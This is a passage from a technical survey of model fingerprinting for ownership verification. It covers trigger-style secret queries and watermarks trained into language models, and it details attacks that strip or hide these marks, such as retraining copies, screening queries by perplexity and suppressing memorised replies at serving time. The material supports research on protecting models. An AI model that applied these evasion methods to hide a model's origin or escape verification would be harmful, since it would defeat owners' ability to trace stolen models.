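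The evidence that MCEdit's fingerprint stays hidden from ordinary users is weaker. People rarely type its queries, which mix languages within a phrase, such as a Chinese word followed by a Russian one. Li and colleagues inserted FPEdit's English phrases into ordinary sentences, which triggered FPEdit's fingerprint in about 59 per cent of cases when the phrase came last. The same phrases never triggered MCEdit's fingerprint, but they are not MCEdit's queries.

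Some accepted replies are also ones that an innocent model might give naturally. "Transformer" is accepted for a query meaning "core architecture", and OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta, Zhipu or Anthropic for one meaning "model owner". The three models gave none of the accepted replies before editing, but an owner should test many more innocent models before relying on such pairs.

In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) build their queries from less widely used languages. They expect ordinary fine-tuning, which is mostly in English, to leave the parts of the network that handle those languages unchanged. After calculating an edit, they shrink the part that lies outside the activity patterns typical of the query's language. On the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, this step raised the initial success rate from 88 to 93 per cent.

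To test the idea, Cui and colleagues measured how strongly fine-tuning on English instructions pulled on the input weights of different words. The pull on their mixed-language words was 24 times weaker than on the English words in FPEdit's queries, but more than five times the average for the whole vocabulary. The pull on the characters in Instructional Fingerprinting's queries was weaker than on the mixed-language words, yet that method did not withstand fine-tuning. The fingerprint edits are also in other layers, so this measurement is only indirect evidence.

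The fingerprint lasted fairly well except under pruning. On Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate was 88 per cent after general fine-tuning, 94 per cent after training on mathematics and 95 per cent after four-bit quantisation, but pruning 40 per cent of the weights reduced it to 17 per cent. MCEdit scored only 11 per cent in the same pruning test, far below its results in the table above. Cui and colleagues deleted the smallest weights, while Li and colleagues chose which weights to delete by both their size and how much the network uses them. Deleting by size alone probably also does more harm to the copy.

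### Contradictions as queries, and marks that can be added

An owner can also train the model to respond to a rule instead of a list of queries. CTCC spreads the cue over several turns of a conversation. For example, a user says they don't like drinking water, and later says they drank three bottles today. The contradiction makes the marked model give a fixed reply. If one such conversation leaks, the owner can write another that follows the same rule.

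Training uses three kinds of conversation: some with a contradiction, some that begin in the same way but stay consistent, and ordinary ones. The second group teaches the model not to react to the topic alone. According to *CTCC*, quantisation to eight or four bits left the success rate at 100 per cent on both Llama 2 and Mistral. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a marked Qwen2.5-3B still gave the identifying reply in all 95 test conversations after each of four fine-tuning runs. Pruning half the weights eliminated the reply from both three-billion-weight models, but 60 to 70 per cent of the replies survived in Qwen2.5-7B.

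The Fingerprint Vector method addresses a practical problem for companies that build many models from one base. Instead of training a mark into each, the owner embeds it in the base model once, subtracts the original weights, and adds the difference to every related model:

$$\theta_{\text{marked}} = \theta_{\text{model}} + (\theta_{\text{base, marked}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Adding a mark through weight arithmetic is similar to merging, and it requires models with matching architectures and, in practice, closely related weights. The method's designers report that the added mark is usually about as durable as one trained in directly, though sometimes slightly less so. The arithmetic also works in reverse, so anyone with both a marked and an unmarked version of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other to recover the difference.

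### A faint signal in every answer on one subject

All of these methods depend on the model reproducing particular replies. Gloaguen and colleagues instead spread a statistical signal through every answer on a chosen subject, which in their main experiments is anything written in French. They adapt a text watermark that uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly before the model chooses each token. A quarter of the tokens go on a green list and the rest on a red one. The watermark then adds 4 to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by about 55.

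The watermark's effect depends on how much choice the model has. If green tokens together have a 25 per cent chance, the watermark raises it to about 95 per cent. If one red token has a 99.9 per cent chance, perhaps because it completes a sum, the green tokens' chance rises only to about 5 per cent. A subject that allows many phrasings therefore carries the signal better than one with fixed answers.

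A thief who runs a stolen copy would leave out the watermarking code, so the owner has to train the signal into the weights. If $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, $p_\theta$ the marked model's, and $G$ stands for the green-list adjustment, training on French text minimises

$$\sum_t K\big(G(p_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t})),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. On other text, a second term penalises any token that has become more likely than it was in the original model.

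To check a suspect model, the verifier sends many questions in French, joins the answers together and removes repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens. If $n$ pairs remain and a share $\hat\gamma$ of them end in a green token, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\hat\gamma - 0.25}{\beta\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}}.$$

The correction $\beta$ is at most 1, so setting it to 1 is cautious. Suppose that 27 per cent of 10,000 pairs end in a green token. The denominator is 0.00433, and

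$$Z = \frac{0.02}{0.00433} \approx 4.6.$$

A value this high would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. Gloaguen and colleagues allow a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which requires $Z$ to exceed 3.09, so the test clearly identifies this model as marked. With only 200 pairs, the same 27 per cent gives $Z \approx 0.65$, and a value at least that high occurs by chance about a quarter of the time.

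This calculation avoids the main problem with thresholds taken from a few reference models. About a quarter of an innocent model's tokens should be green, whatever its habits, as long as its text is varied enough and independent of the secret key. Text from a model trained on the marked model's French answers would not be independent of the key.

Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models of one to eight billion weights. Using 1,000 questions, their test detected the mark in all five repetitions under each of 25 ordinary conditions, including fine-tuning, quantisation and the removal of half the weights. It also detected the mark under five conditions meant to be harder for this fingerprint, such as fine-tuning on French conversations. The test never detected the mark in the unmarked originals. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test merging.

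Average benchmark accuracy barely changed, but the French answers got worse. Another language model rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average fell from 6.9 to 4.8 for French answers and from 6.9 to 6.6 for general questions. One marked model's French advice on repairing a tap includes the English word "little" mid-sentence. An owner can reduce the damage by weakening the watermark, but the verifier must then ask more questions.

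### The way an answer reaches its conclusion

PROSE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in September 2026, marks meaning instead of word choice. For each subject area, the owner writes four secret templates that specify how concepts relate in an answer's closing sentence. One template for mathematics fits both "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added". The templates are written in Abstract Meaning Representation, a standard notation for representing a sentence as a graph of concepts and their relations.

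To make training data, the owner asks a stronger model to solve problems and end each solution with a sentence that follows a template, then keeps only the answers whose closing sentence fits closely enough. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary instructions, so that it would learn to use the templates only on the chosen subject. The verifier asks 100 new questions, and another language model judges whether each closing sentence fits one of the templates.

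None of the three unmarked models produced a match on 100 mathematics questions. Their true rate could still be above zero, so Sun and colleagues use the highest rate $p_0$ that would give no matches in 100 answers at least 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1 - p_0)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_0 \approx 0.0295.$$

To keep the false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold at

$$100\,p_0 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5,$$

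which they round up to 22 matches. This assumes that the answers are roughly independent and that other innocent models match no more often than these three.

PROSE passed the test in all 57 combinations of three models and 19 conditions. Only 18 of these altered the model's weights, through quantisation or pruning. The others changed the sampling settings or system prompt, or reworded the question or answer. For the mathematics version, the lowest score among the 57 was 79 matches out of 100, after the answers were translated into French and back. In separate fine-tuning tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the score was between 87 and 99.

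The threshold is less reliable for a second version trained on medical questions, where the unmarked models matched 6 to 10 per cent of the time, well above the assumed 2.95 per cent. The same calculation using the highest of these rates would give a threshold of about 35. The marked models would still have passed, since their lowest score was 64.

The distillation results are more unusual. Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 answers from a marked Qwen2.5-3B and varied how many of them were answers to mathematics problems:

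| Mathematics answers among the 1,000 | Matches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 200 | 82 |
| 400 | 89 |
| 800 | 93 |

The students never saw the verifier's questions, but any answer to a mathematics problem can display the mark. An attacker can avoid it by leaving mathematics out of the training data, but then the student doesn't copy the teacher's mathematical skill. Instructional Fingerprinting, Perinucleus pairs, CTCC and the watermark failed at every proportion, as did Chain and Hash, another method based on secret questions. The secret replies never reach the student, for the same reason that MergePrint's don't. The watermark appears in ordinary answers, but a few hundred of them may be too few to teach such a faint preference.

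### Comparing the watermark with PROSE

Sun and colleagues tested the methods on the same copies of Qwen2.5-3B. In this table, the percentages are the share of queries that showed the fingerprint, while the watermark column gives the result of its significance test:

| Alteration | IF | Perinucleus | CTCC | Watermark | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67% | 100% | detected | 98% |
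| Four-bit quantisation | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | detected | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda method) | 0% | 0% | 0% | detected | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 0% | 0% | 100% | missed | 99% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 25% | 0% | 100% | missed | 87% |
| Fine-tuned on French conversations | 13% | 0% | 100% | missed | 99% |

The watermark in the table had less training than its designers gave it, which may explain part of PROSE's large lead in durability. Gloaguen and colleagues adjusted all the weights over 160,000 text sequences, while Sun and colleagues used 20,000 and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Sun and colleagues also placed the watermark in mathematics, which allows less choice of words than French. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned their own marked Qwen2.5-3B on similar data, they detected the watermark every time. Both designs therefore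 appear to withstand ordinary fine-tuning if the owner trains them well, but there is evidence of surviving distillation only for PROSE. Neither study tested merging.

PROSE needs fewer queries than the watermark because each answer is a nearly clear yes or no. Its standard test uses 100 questions, and by the same formula a verifier with 30 would need 12 matches. The watermark test uses 1,000 questions, which cost about 20 cents, although 100 were enough for Llama-3.1-8B even after fine-tuning on French. Embedding PROSE also takes less training data, with 1,000 examples compared with about 82 million tokens for the watermark. The watermark's advantage is that its threshold comes from a secret random key instead of the behaviour of three unmarked models.

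The two designs are harder to compare on fidelity. The watermark clearly lowered the quality of French answers. PROSE raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by nearly five percentage points, and accuracy on mathematics problems from 56 to 65 per cent. But the marked model had learned from a stronger model's solutions, and the resulting improvement could easily hide some harm from the templates. A fairer test would compare it with a model trained on the same solutions without the required endings. Sun and colleagues used only about 100 questions for most benchmarks, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

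### Why a weakly learned mark disappears sooner

A fingerprint can pass its first test and still be close to failing. Suppose one model gives its secret reply with a probability of 55 per cent and another with 99 per cent. Both pass if the verifier takes each model's most likely reply. Their log-odds are 0.2 and 4.6, so if later training lowers both by 2, the probabilities fall to 14 and 93 per cent, and only the second model still passes.

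The Perinucleus results follow this pattern. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the models with weaker marks lost more of them to the same quantisation:

| Model | No alteration | Eight-bit | Four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 69% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 53% |

The strongest mark was also in the largest model, so size may explain part of the difference.

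The strength of the watermark is its excess of green tokens, and $Z$ is proportional to that excess. The lightly trained watermarks of Sun and colleagues started at a $Z$ of about 8.9 in Qwen2.5-7B, 5.1 in Qwen2.5-3B and 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B. Since the threshold is 3.09, the first could lose about 65 per cent of its excess and still pass, the second 39 per cent, and the third only 6 per cent. The Llama watermark failed under 7 of the 19 conditions, some as mild as a different sampling temperature, while both Qwen watermarks passed under all 19. However, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on general instructions reduced its $Z$ from 5.1 to about 2, below the threshold.

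A verifier can sometimes make up for a weakened watermark by asking more questions to collect more text. $Z$ grows with the square root of the amount of text, so if later training halves the excess, four times as much text restores the original value. Repeating a secret question does not help in the same way once the model no longer gives the secret reply.

How long a mark lasts also depends on how much the later training overlaps with the text it covers. Gloaguen and colleagues compared their French-only watermark with one that covered all the model's text. They fine-tuned both models on non-French data and tested them with French questions, and the French-only watermark faded much less. Ordinary English text has no excess of green tokens, so training on it directly weakens the fully watermarked model's preference for them, and some of this effect apparently carries over to French.

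## Whether surviving ordinary alterations means surviving a deliberate attack

Most of the evidence that fingerprints last comes from changes people make for reasons other than removing them. Many designers consider this the right test because people who reuse a model normally fine-tune, prune or merge it, so a fingerprint that survives those changes will identify most copies. A deliberate attack takes data, skill and computing power, and a thief with enough of all three could train a model instead. The thief also does not know the owner's secrets. Cui and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who may suspect that a model carries a fingerprint but does not know its form. This attacker can fine-tune, quantise or prune the copy, or block questions that look abnormal.

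Critics answer that a security claim must hold against an attacker who knows the method and lacks only its secrets. Thieves can read published papers, and once one person has written a removal program, others can run it without much skill. Zong, Chow and colleagues (2024) object in *IPRemover* that earlier tests on image classifiers used only general attacks, so nobody had thoroughly checked whether the fingerprints could withstand an attack aimed at them.

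The two sides disagree largely about what such an attack costs, and experiments can measure that.

### Retraining a copy to work differently inside

RemovalNet, the attack by Yao and colleagues, exploits the fact that a network has far more weights than its task requires, so many different settings give the right answers. Fingerprints of image classifiers often depend on details that the task doesn't fix, such as which neurons respond to a picture and exactly where the decision boundary runs. RemovalNet continues training the copy so that these details move away from the protected model's, while the answers to ordinary pictures stay mostly the same.

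The attacker needs the weights and some pictures resembling the training data, but not the secret queries or even the name of the fingerprinting method. On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues attacked a classifier with 90.58 per cent accuracy, using a small part of its training data. They then ran several of the tests described earlier:

| Test | Fine-tuned copy | Copy after RemovalNet | Independent models | Threshold |
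|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IPGuard* matching rate | 0.885 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| ModelDiff similarity | 0.998 | 0.321 | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| ZEST distance | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepJudge layer output distance | 0.01 | 12.62 | 10.72 | 6.49 |

A verifier sending 100 *IPGuard* queries would see about 88 matches from the fine-tuned copy but only six from the attacked one. The attack lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, while fine-tuning alone had lowered it by two or three. Broad behavioural patterns did no better than single answers, and white-box access to the layers did not help DeepJudge.

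The gap was wider on ImageNet. Fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer with 88 million weights matched 77 to 82 per cent of *IPGuard*'s queries, but the attacked copy matched 0.3 per cent, against a threshold of 20.1 per cent. The attack lowered the copy's accuracy from 71.13 to 69.39 per cent, which was still higher than the 64.57 per cent average of the independent models that Yao and colleagues trained for comparison.

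The main experiments used 1,000 training steps of 128 pictures each, equivalent to about two and a half passes over the CIFAR-10 training set. In a separate test, the attack still worked with 750 pictures of skin lesions or 400 of faces, though accuracy was lower with less data. Yao and colleagues compared RemovalNet with KnockoffNets, which trains a student on the protected model's answers. KnockoffNets needed 6,000 to 8,000 steps to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 2,000 to 3,000 on one of the face tasks. Yao and colleagues conclude that RemovalNet saves 50 to 85 per cent of the computation. The real saving is probably smaller, because each RemovalNet step includes its own search and so takes longer than an ordinary step. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that an effective attack needs nearly as many resources as training a new model.

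RemovalNet's success depends partly on the detection thresholds. On a task that classifies faces by gender, the attacked copies still matched 30 per cent of *IPGuard*'s queries, while independent models matched only 4 per cent. The copies escaped detection because the threshold was 41 per cent. At least one of the reference models used to set this threshold must have scored far above the independent models in the results. A threshold of 10 per cent would probably have caught most of the attacked copies on both face tasks and on skin lesions. It would not have helped on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or traffic signs; on traffic signs, attacked copies and independent models both matched about a quarter of the queries.

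ZEST also withstood the attack in one case, smile recognition when the attacker used faces from another dataset. The average ZEST distance was 0.10, below the 0.20 threshold and so a sign of copying, although Yao and colleagues count all ten copies as unrecognised.

The attack also has limits. Yao and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, and the copy always had the same architecture as the original. They suggest that it could work on language models but did not test this. They also did not try it on queries that an owner had rehearsed on simulated copies. The attacker needs suitable data too. On skin lesions, accuracy fell by 3.3 points when the attacker used pictures from a different collection, compared with 1.2 points when the attacker had some of the original data.

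They tested one possible countermeasure, DeepJudge's robustness distance, but it could not distinguish attacked copies from independent models. The independent models resisted the adversarial examples about as often as the protected model did, so the test was unlikely to identify a copy that had changed much.

### Training a replacement without the original data

IPRemover tests whether an attacker's lack of data protects the fingerprint, as an owner with rare or confidential data might hope. It uses the copied model to generate artificial training images, then trains a new network from random weights on them. The new network also learns from the protected model's outputs, but in a way that limits how closely it resembles that model.

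The attack works because a trained network retains enough information about its training data for someone to generate usable substitutes. The attacker needs the network's weights, but not the original data or any knowledge of the fingerprint. The attack also needs computing power, since for CIFAR-10 it generates 50,000 pictures before training the new network. Zong and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with one GPU.

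They closely examined one fingerprint, MetaFinger, whose queries are noisy pictures that only the protected model and its copies should classify correctly. The protected CIFAR-10 model was 90.9 per cent accurate, and a suspect model counted as a copy if it matched more than 62 per cent of the queries.

| How the new network learned | Accuracy | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, using traffic signs | 85.3% | 85% |
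| Ordinary distillation, using CIFAR-100 pictures | 89.4% | 99% |
| IPRemover, no original data | 83.0% | 44% |
| IPRemover, 1% of the original data | 84.6% | 40% |
| IPRemover, 5% of the original data | 87.4% | 33% |

MetaFinger easily identified the students produced by ordinary distillation, even those trained on pictures of traffic signs. A designer who had tested only these students would have concluded that the fingerprint was robust. A little original data helped the attacker make a copy that was both more accurate and less like the protected model.

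IPRemover, using no original data, also evaded *IPGuard* and DeepJudge on CIFAR-10, as well as three embedded fingerprints, one of which nearly survived at 84 per cent against a threshold of 87. *IPGuard* recognised the copies on traffic signs, where they matched 6 per cent of its queries against a threshold of 3 per cent. Zong and colleagues discount this result because the threshold came from only two independent models and would probably rise with more. That seems fair, and it doesn't undermine their successes, since adding reference models could only make the fingerprint thresholds easier to evade.

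The copies' loss of accuracy is a better argument for the designers. The copies were 9.5 points less accurate than the protected model in the *IPGuard* test on CIFAR-10, and 5.6 points less accurate on traffic signs. At 83.7 per cent, the CIFAR-10 copy would fall short of the 85.55 per cent that Lukas and colleagues require for a successful removal. Zong and colleagues used the same settings throughout and expect that an attacker who adjusted them to the defence could do better. For now, though, an attacker with no data clearly loses more accuracy by removing a fingerprint than one with a few thousand suitable pictures.

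### Hiding a fingerprint while serving a language model

In 2025, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten black-box fingerprints, all for language models. All the attacks used serving-time evasion, which leaves the weights unchanged. The results therefore show that a host can hide a fingerprint behind an online interface, but not that anyone has removed it from the model.

Nasery and colleagues trace the success of their attacks to four weaknesses, and many of the schemes have more than one. Seven schemes check for memorised wording. The host does not know the secret reply, but its first word is usually among the words to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the host can suppress those words. Suppressing them for every question makes the model less useful, especially for short factual questions, where the most likely word is often the right answer.

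A model tends to give a memorised reply an unusually high probability, so the host can avoid most of that damage by interfering only when the probability is suspiciously high. Five schemes have this weakness. Owners can't fix it by training the reply less firmly, because weakly learned replies disappear sooner under ordinary fine-tuning.

Four schemes use queries that look nothing like normal questions. A host can measure this with the log-perplexity of a query, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising:

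$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the query's $i$-th token and $p$ is its probability given the tokens before it. The log-perplexity is about 3 for an ordinary question whose typical token has a probability of 1 in 20, and about 9.9 for an optimised string whose typical token has a probability of 1 in 20,000. A small, old model such as GPT-2 is often enough to distinguish ordinary questions from optimised strings, so the host needs little compute to screen queries.

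The last weakness is that fingerprint replies can share statistical traits that also appear in the model's other replies. Nasery and colleagues studied an earlier version of the watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues later tested in French. The marked model was supposed to prefer green tokens only when writing about health care. But when Nasery and colleagues started it off with common English words, about 35 per cent of the resulting texts clearly showed the preference. An attacker can estimate the preference from such texts and counteract it, with the help of another model that uses the same tokens.

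All of these attacks require control of the model and its replies, but none requires retraining it. The headline success rates were 100 per cent for eight schemes, 94 for EditMF and 65 for the watermark. EditMF teaches the model facts about novels that don't exist, while Implicit Fingerprints pairs natural questions with plausible replies. The more detailed results show what happened when the verifier accepted looser matches, and how much normalised utility the host gave up:

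| Scheme | Headline rate | Rate with looser matching | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100% | under 10% |
| Chain and Hash | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| FPEdit | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | about 70% on a Llama model | very little |
| RoFL, ProFLingo, MergePrint | 100% | queries blocked | very little |
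| Health-care watermark | 65% | – | about 8% |

The verifier's matching rule matters most against simple attacks. The simplest attack, tried on Instructional Fingerprinting, defeated every query when the verifier compared the opening tokens exactly, 80 per cent when it compared the opening text, and 38 per cent when it looked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. Nasery and colleagues needed stronger attacks to overcome the looser rules.

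These rates also measure how many queries fail, not how many models escape recognition. In the EditMF test on a Llama model, each of 16 fingerprints passed if the model gave the right name in answer to any of four versions of the question. An attack success rate of 70 per cent leaves about five fingerprints. If an innocent model had a 1 per cent chance of passing each one by luck, it would pass at least five in fewer than one in two million tests, so the owner would still have strong evidence.

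The same is true of the watermark. Nasery and colleagues tested each reply separately and counted it as a failure if its p-value was above 0.01. The attack raised the median p-value from about $10^{-11}$ to 0.05, or a $Z$ of about 1.6. But a verifier can combine replies, and $Z$ grows with the square root of the amount of text. If a typical reply has a $Z$ of 1.6, 100 replies together have a $Z$ of about 16, far above the threshold of 3.09. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would help the verifier, but warn that a host might notice the queries' common subject and block it. They still consider the watermark more secure than memorised replies.

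### Re-tests in 2026

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* offers the clearest comparison between ordinary and deliberate changes. It covers three schemes: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash, and Implicit Fingerprints. Further fine-tuning removed none of the secret replies, while two new serving-time attacks suppressed 90 to 100 per cent of them. The fine-tuning must have been fairly mild, because Instructional Fingerprinting often failed after fine-tuning in other studies. A designer who had run only that fine-tuning test would still have reported perfect robustness for all three schemes.

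The same experiments included MEraser, an attack that does change the weights and also eliminated 90 to 100 per cent of the replies. Deliberate removal from a language model is therefore possible, but MEraser needed different training settings for each scheme. An attacker who does not know which fingerprint a model carries would struggle to find settings that remove it without harming the model. Cruder approaches were unreliable. A filter for telltale words such as "FINGERPRINT" stopped every query from Instructional Fingerprinting but none from the other two schemes. Merging worked for only one combination of model and scheme, and only when the two merged models contributed equally.

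A host can also rewrite text with another language model, though Nasery and colleagues assume that the host has no other model as good as the stolen one. Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of rewriting on three models: paraphrasing the questions, translating the questions into another language and back, and doing the same to the replies. Instructional Fingerprinting failed in all nine cases and Perinucleus in eight, while CTCC and PROSE passed in all nine. But Instructional Fingerprinting survived in all three models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested with paraphrased questions. The two studies used partly different models and trained the fingerprints separately, so a single re-test of this kind is not strong evidence for or against a scheme.

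### Whether later designs follow the recommendations

Nasery and colleagues end with four recommendations. Queries should be indistinguishable from ordinary questions, replies should not stand out in the model's probabilities, and verification should not depend on exact memorisation. Finally, fingerprints should be independent of one another, and an attacker should not be able to discover them by prompting the model.

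Fingerprint queries can look natural. Gloaguen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5-mini to pick out fingerprint queries from ordinary ones. It recognised those of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the French questions that test for the watermark. PROSE uses new questions about mathematics or medicine. Both designs also avoid memorised replies, as does *ForgetMark* (2026), which trains a model to forget certain answers to natural questions so that a verifier can check whether those answers have become less probable. A host searching for overconfident replies should not detect this change, though the verifier needs some way to estimate probabilities.

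Some newer designs still rely on memorisation. In July 2026, Cui and colleagues proposed mixed-language fingerprints that link each query to one reply. The verifier checks whether the model's output begins with that reply. The attacker they consider can filter abnormal queries but does not suppress replies, although suppression was the attack that worked best on similar schemes.

An intrinsic fingerprint can avoid planting anything for an attacker to discover. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, present one called TOPF. The verifier sends ordinary questions about logic, code and mathematics to the suspect model, then calculates how probable each token of its replies is according to the protected model and several public reference models. A small trained network condenses these probabilities into a vector $z$. If $c_s$ is the typical vector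 for the protected model and $c_m$ ranges over the typical vectors of the protected and reference models, the score is

$$\text{sim}(z, c_s) \cdot \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\text{sim}(z, c_s))}{\sum_m \exp(\kappa\,\text{sim}(z, c_m))},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score distinguishes between close candidates. A suspect scores highly only if it is close to the protected model and clearly closer to it than to the others. With false positives limited to 3 per cent, TOPF recognised between 54 and 100 per cent of derived models, depending on the protected model.

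TOPF arguably meets all four recommendations, but that does not make it secure. Yang and colleagues allow their attacker to use any kind of post-processing, but the copies in their main tests came from fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and ordinary changes to how a host runs a model. RemovalNet is a reason for caution because it defeated fingerprints that, like TOPF's, were intrinsic rather than planted. An attacker might similarly train a language model to change its wording habits while keeping its abilities.

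The recommendation about independence is harder to apply because it conflicts with what makes the watermark and PROSE durable. Both combine weak or moderate evidence from many replies, so the replies must have something in common. An attacker who holds the weights can generate as many replies as they like and look for what they share. A marked PROSE model ends nearly every mathematics answer in one of four secret patterns, so the patterns may not stay secret for long. Sun and colleagues accept that someone who inferred the patterns could filter or rewrite the model's answers, or retrain the model, and they leave resistance to such attacks for future work.

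### Attacks by the designers themselves

Some designers attack their own fingerprints. The frequency-based weight fingerprint for image classifiers, for example, survived its designers' simulated attack until the copy was nearly useless. The five harder conditions that the French watermark survived were also deliberate attacks. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on French conversations in two ways, told it to answer in English, started its replies in English, and rewrote the replies with a paraphraser built to remove this type of watermark. The attacks weakened the signal in individual replies, but 1,000 replies together were enough to detect the watermark.

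These five do not include the attack by Nasery and colleagues, which estimates the secret preference. Gloaguen and colleagues also admit that a host who knew the subject could block every question about it. For a watermark in French, the host would have to turn away all French-speaking users, which they reasonably consider a significant drawback. Blocking a narrower subject would be less of a drawback.

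*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) comes closest to the kind of test that critics want, because it varies what the attacker knows. Its method, LLMPrint, uses optimised prompts that make a model prefer one word to another, and the owner keeps the prompts and word pairs secret. An attacker who had both could train the copy to reverse the preferences and escape detection completely. An attacker who knew the method, its settings and the basic prompt, but not the word pairs, had to train the copy on 300 random pairs instead and was much less successful. When the attacker knew only the general idea, nearly all copies remained detectable.

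The middle case is the most informative because its attacker knows everything except the secrets, which is the standard the critics set. But all three attackers only fine-tuned the copy. LLMPrint finds its prompts with the same kind of search that produces the improbable strings in RoFL and MergePrint, so a host might do better than all three attackers by screening incoming questions for such strings.

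## Whether reliable detection requires access to the weights

One reason to think that reliable detection requires access to the weights is that serving-time evasion doesn't change them, so anyone who can inspect a stolen model's weights can still compare them with the original's. Another is that separately trained language models often give similar answers even though they have billions of different weights. A model's replies also vary between runs and with the system prompt and sampling settings.

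Black-box tests may give weaker evidence than tests on the weights, but an owner can run them without the suspect's cooperation. The people an owner most wants to catch hide a stolen model behind an API and will not volunteer its weights, and the owner may need evidence from the model's replies before a court will order their disclosure. Replies are also the only place to look for traces of a protected model in a student model trained from scratch.

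How much weaker it is depends on the methods and on the models used to test them.

### The LeaFBench comparison

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The benchmark contains 149 model instances, counting these models and their derivatives. It covers 13 techniques, apparently counting pretraining as one. Six of the others change the weights: instruction tuning (which teaches a base model to follow requests), general fine-tuning, fine-tuning only a small set of weights, quantisation, merging and distillation. The remaining six change how the host runs the model: three kinds of system prompt, different sampling settings, retrieved documents, and simple attempts at evasion.

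Thirteen base and instruction-tuned models take turns as the protected model. Comparing each with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs.

Shao and colleagues ran eight methods, none of which changes the protected model. HuRef and Yoon and colleagues' attention-spread method compare weights, REEF compares internal activity, and a method called Gradient compares gradient statistics. The other four are black-box. TRAP searches for a prompt ending that makes the protected model give a chosen answer. MET tests whether two models' replies could come from the same distribution, LLMmap uses a trained network to turn replies into a vector, and SEF averages numerical summaries of the replies' meaning.

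| Method | Access | AUC | Copies detected at 1% false positives | AUC on fine-tuned copies | Seconds for four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread | White-box | 0.995 | 99.2% | 0.981 | 44 |
| HuRef | White-box | 0.994 | 94.3% | 0.984 | 50 |
| REEF | White-box | 0.896 | 63.4% | 0.843 | 44 |
| Gradient | White-box | 0.798 | 37.4% | 0.731 | 110 |
| TRAP | Black-box | 0.712 | 22.7% | 0.619 | 10,999 |
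| MET | Black-box | 0.654 | 35.6% | 0.505 | 75 |
| LLMmap | Black-box | 0.632 | 25.3% | 0.535 | 78 |
| SEF | Black-box | 0.581 | 28.2% | 0.542 | 1,113 |

With false positives limited to 1 per cent, the attention-spread method missed fewer than one derived model in 100, while the best black-box method missed nearly two in three. Fine-tuning made the difference larger. MET had an AUC of 0.770 on unaltered base models but did no better than chance on fine-tuned ones. REEF's AUC fell from 0.987 to 0.843, while those of the two weight-based methods fell by less than 0.02.

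Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. SEF classified 87.9 per cent of pairs correctly. But if the instances are spread fairly evenly over the seven families, about six pairs in seven are unrelated, so a test that labelled every pair unrelated would be right about 86 per cent of the time.

The black-box methods did better when the protected model was instruction-tuned. TRAP's AUC ranged from 0.776 to 0.889 for these models and from 0.504 to 0.707 for base models. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more predictably, while base models produce rambling text. Black-box detection is therefore somewhat more promising for chat models than the averages indicate.

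### What LeaFBench leaves out

LeaFBench includes only two deliberate manipulations: rewriting the query with a smaller language model and adding random noise to the output scores. Neither disguises the weights. A careful attacker could defeat attention spread, the highest-scoring method, with almost no effort by rescaling the query and key weights. The results are good evidence that weight access is enough to recognise undisguised copies, but little evidence about disguised ones.

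Both weight-based methods had an AUC of 1.000 on distilled models, but they could achieve this only if the students had started from the protected models' weights.

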